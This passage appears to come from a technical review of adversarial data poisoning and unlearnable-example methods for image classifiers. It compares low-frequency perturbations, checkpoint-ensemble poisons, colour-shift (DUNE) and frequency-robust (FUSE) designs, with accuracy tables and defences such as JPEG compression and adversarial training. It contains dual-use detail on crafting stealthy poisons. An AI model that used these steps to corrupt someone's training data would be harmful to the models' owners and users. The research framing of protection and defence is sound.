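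$$V_{jk}=N_jN_k\sum_{a=0}^{d-1}\sum_{b=0}^{d-1}X_{ab}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)k\Big],$$

where $N_j$ and $N_k$ are scaling constants. Small values of $j$ and $k$ correspond to broad, smooth waves. For a class-targeted poison, one step would work like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the crafting model's loss on the target class.
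2. Apply the DCT to the gradient.
3. Keep the coefficients of the broadest waves, for example the lowest eighth in each direction, and set the rest to zero.
4. Move the perturbation's own coefficients a small step against what remains, which lowers the loss.
5. Apply the inverse DCT and add the result to the picture.

Suppose the loss gradient along a row of four pixels is (−3, 1, −3, 1). Ordinary PGD would raise the first and third values and lower the others, producing a fine stripe. If the poisoner keeps only the gradient's lowest-frequency component, which is constant, the gradient becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1), and the step raises all four values equally, producing a slight change in brightness instead of a stripe.

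Enforcing a budget on each colour value can break this limit. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the sign function in PGD leaks some low-frequency information into high frequencies, because it turns a smooth wave into a square one with sharp edges. Clipping can have a similar effect. A poisoner who wants to satisfy both limits exactly could skip the sign function and scale down the whole perturbation until its largest value fits the budget, since reducing a wave's amplitude does not change its frequency.

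Smooth perturbations also have to be larger. In Guo and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, an attack with no frequency limit always fooled the network, with a typical change of about 1.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack limited to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the coefficients, still always succeeded, but the typical change rose to about 2.1. With the lowest thirty-second, the attack succeeded only 56% of the time.

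These experiments attacked trained networks, and the benefits may not carry over to poisoning. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations transferred better to adversarially trained networks but not between ordinary ones, and most victims in poisoning experiments are ordinary networks. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. Keeping the lowest eighth of a CIFAR-10 image's frequencies in each direction would leave the poisoner 48 numbers to adjust instead of 3,072. A direct test would be to train a separate victim on each of several class-targeted poisons made with different frequency limits, but the published comparisons of adversarial poisons do not appear to include one.

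### Stronger poisons at a quarter of the budget

A poisoner can also keep the ordinary kind of perturbation but use a smaller budget more effectively. Chen and colleagues did this with their class-targeted poison at 2/255, the clearest success in making an adversarial poison less visible. They reasoned that a poison should exploit weaknesses in the whole training process, so they looked for perturbed images that a network gets wrong at every stage of training.

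Their full method trains one ResNet-18 for 120 passes through the data and saves a copy, or checkpoint, after every eighth pass. It then takes 30 steps on each image. At each step, all 15 checkpoints supply a gradient that moves the image's features toward the average features of the target class. Simply adding up these gradients can lead to a poor local solution, so the method first makes 15 trial moves. Each trial picks one checkpoint $k$ at random and adds

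$$G_k(\hat{x})-G_k(x)+\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}G_j(x)$$

to a running total, where $G_k$ is that checkpoint's gradient, $x$ is the current image and $\hat{x}$ is the trial image. The difference between the first two terms shows how the gradient changes as the image moves. The actual step then follows the sign of the total.

The table gives victims' clean accuracy at 2/255, in percent. The ordinary class-targeted poison in the top row used about as much computation.

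| Poison and dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 41.35 | 52.22 | 43.28 | 48.04 |
| Checkpoints, CIFAR-10 | 14.68 | 23.66 | 15.02 | 17.99 |
| Checkpoints, CIFAR-100 | 21.16 | 66.73 | 21.85 | 27.49 |
| Checkpoints, ImageNet subset | 8.80 | 27.00 | 9.40 | 30.80 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 holds for every architecture. On CIFAR-100, however, the VGG16 victim kept 66.73% accuracy, compared with about 75% for networks trained on clean data, so a data owner can't rely on this budget against an unknown architecture. The ImageNet test was easier for the poisoner in one respect, because Chen and colleagues perturbed only ten very different classes of the 100 the network learned, and measured accuracy on those ten.

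They describe the perturbations as invisible even under close inspection and show sample images as evidence, including photographs with plain backgrounds. No viewers judged the images. The claim is plausible, since the PSNR can't fall below 42.1 dB when no value changes by more than 2, but a small study with viewers would be better evidence.

A smaller budget also helps the victim, who can use adversarial training with a smaller defence budget and lose less clean accuracy. Even at 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy on the checkpoint poison from 4.73% to 82.51%. Chen and colleagues got around this defence by adding an unrestricted change to a single pixel of each image. The same adversarial training then reached only 13.19% accuracy, although a version of the training that limited the total length of the change reached 71.01%. A single bright pixel may also be easier to spot than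 thousands of tiny changes.

### Fine patterns, smooth patterns and compression

Making a poison less visible conflicts with making it harder to filter, because JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail that people hardly notice. Compression is most likely to remove a perturbation hidden in that detail.

Broad patterns survive because JPEG records them more precisely than fine ones. With its standard brightness table at quality 50, JPEG rounds each block's average brightness in steps of two levels out of 255, so a patch 8 levels too bright stays too bright after compression. But in a clear sky or on a cheek, such a patch can look like a blotch, and a shift across the whole picture can look like a tint.

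A slight uniform tint may arouse less suspicion than a blotch. Someone who scrapes a photograph usually has no original to compare it with and may attribute the tint to the camera or the lighting, but a blotch in a clear sky looks wrong even without the original. Scores such as SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, so they do not capture this difference.

Using more checkpoints does not resolve the conflict. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chen and colleagues' poison against several defences on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 9.42% accuracy with no defence, 9.66% with greyscale images and 81.12% with JPEG compression.

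### Adding a colour shift

Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by combining two perturbations in a method called DUNE. The first is an ordinary class-targeted poison with a budget of 8/255. It is made with five checkpoints of a ResNet-18 and uses the same shift of three classes as Fowl and colleagues. The second adds a fixed amount of red, green and blue to every image in a class.

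The method chooses the three amounts to make the crafting model predict the same wrong class. Because each class has only three numbers to find, the method searches for them without gradients, testing ten candidates at a time and moving them toward the best found so far. The table shows a ResNet-18 victim's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. All three poisons used the five checkpoints.

| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
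|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine perturbation | 12.77 | 9.82 | 80.65 | 77.50 |
| Colour shift | 20.70 | 64.44 | 31.93 | 28.96 |
| Both | 12.54 | 11.85 | 31.18 | 24.41 |

JPEG compression removes most of the harm from the fine perturbation but not from the colour shift, and greyscale conversion does the reverse, so neither defence is enough when both perturbations are present.

Only the fine perturbation is clearly an adversarial poison that adds a wrong class's features. The colour shift is also optimized toward the wrong class, but it has only three numbers, which can hardly make a bird resemble a dog. It more likely works as a shortcut, with each class recognizable by its own tint. A control with random tints would help show whether the target class matters.

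The colour shift may also be much larger than 8/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues limit it through penalties that apply only when PSNR falls below 20 dB, SSIM falls below 0.80 or LPIPS exceeds 0.03. A uniform shift of 25/255 satisfies the PSNR limit, and SSIM hardly reacts to uniform shifts, so LPIPS is the main limit on them. They report no visibility scores or viewer judgements for the finished images. If the shifts are large, that would help explain why adversarial training fails, since it guarantees protection only against changes within the defence budget.

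A victim who suspects a tint can remove much of it by standardizing the colours of each picture. Doing this along with JPEG compression raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on DUNE-poisoned data to 67.97%, while accuracy was about 80% with the other poisons in the same test. DUNE therefore still does some damage, but much less than against a victim unaware of the colour shift. Zhang and colleagues observe that claims about protective perturbations most often fail against such informed opponents, because the owner cannot revise an image after releasing it.

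### Designs that share only the aim of stealth

Several other recent methods aim for stealth or resistance to filtering without pushing images toward a wrong class. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, train a small network to generate noise that lowers the loss on the correct label, as error-minimizing noise does. At each training step, they delete a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image and require the rest to keep the loss low. They also reward noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies, measured by the entropy

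$$H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at frequency $(u,v)$.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 9.41% accuracy, and 10.13% when a filter removed the higher frequencies first. At 2/255, the figures were 11.00% and 15.53%. Strong compression still weakened the noise. When the victim combined JPEG at quality 10 with the filter, accuracy rose to 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images treated the same way.

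Cai and colleagues argue that existing poisons depend mainly on high frequencies. Their own CIFAR-10 results for error-minimizing noise fit this claim poorly, since filtering raised the victim's accuracy only from 16.42% to 23.56%. The claim should fit adversarial poisons better, but their comparison does not include any. Replacing the correct label in their loss with a target class would produce an adversarial version, which would help test whether wrong-class features can work at every frequency.

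They measured visibility on 100 CIFAR-10 images, without human judges. Their noise had a PSNR of 39.35 dB and an LPIPS of 0.016, the best of six methods on both measures. Its SSIM of 0.992 was the second lowest, though all six scored above 0.99. All six had a budget of 8/255 but typically changed pixel values by only about 3 or 4 levels. An adversarial poison, which changes most values by nearly the full 8, would have a PSNR close to 30 dB. Comparing methods at the same nominal budget can therefore hide a large difference in how much they alter the images.

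Deep Hiding (2024) uses a neural network to embed a chosen pattern with recognizable content in each image. Its designers mainly wanted it to withstand defences. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 10.28% accuracy without a defence and 81.19% with JPEG compression. A pattern with recognizable content can therefore be as fragile as fine noise.

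Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, use "semantic" in a different sense. They want noise that remains effective when a victim starts from a pretrained network and freezes its early layers. In their tests, freezing the first two groups of layers raised the victim's accuracy from 18.47% to 64.93% after training on error-minimizing noise, and from 13.91% to 79.27% after training on autoregressive noise. They suggest that the frozen layers pass on patterns typical of natural images and filter out the rest. They therefore add a requirement to the error-minimizing objective that the noise affect the early layers in a similar way to natural content.

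Early layers trained on other data might let through the natural-image features in an adversarial poison, but these features are fragile, so the layers could still filter them out. The comparison of frozen layers covers five other kinds of poison but not Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted one.
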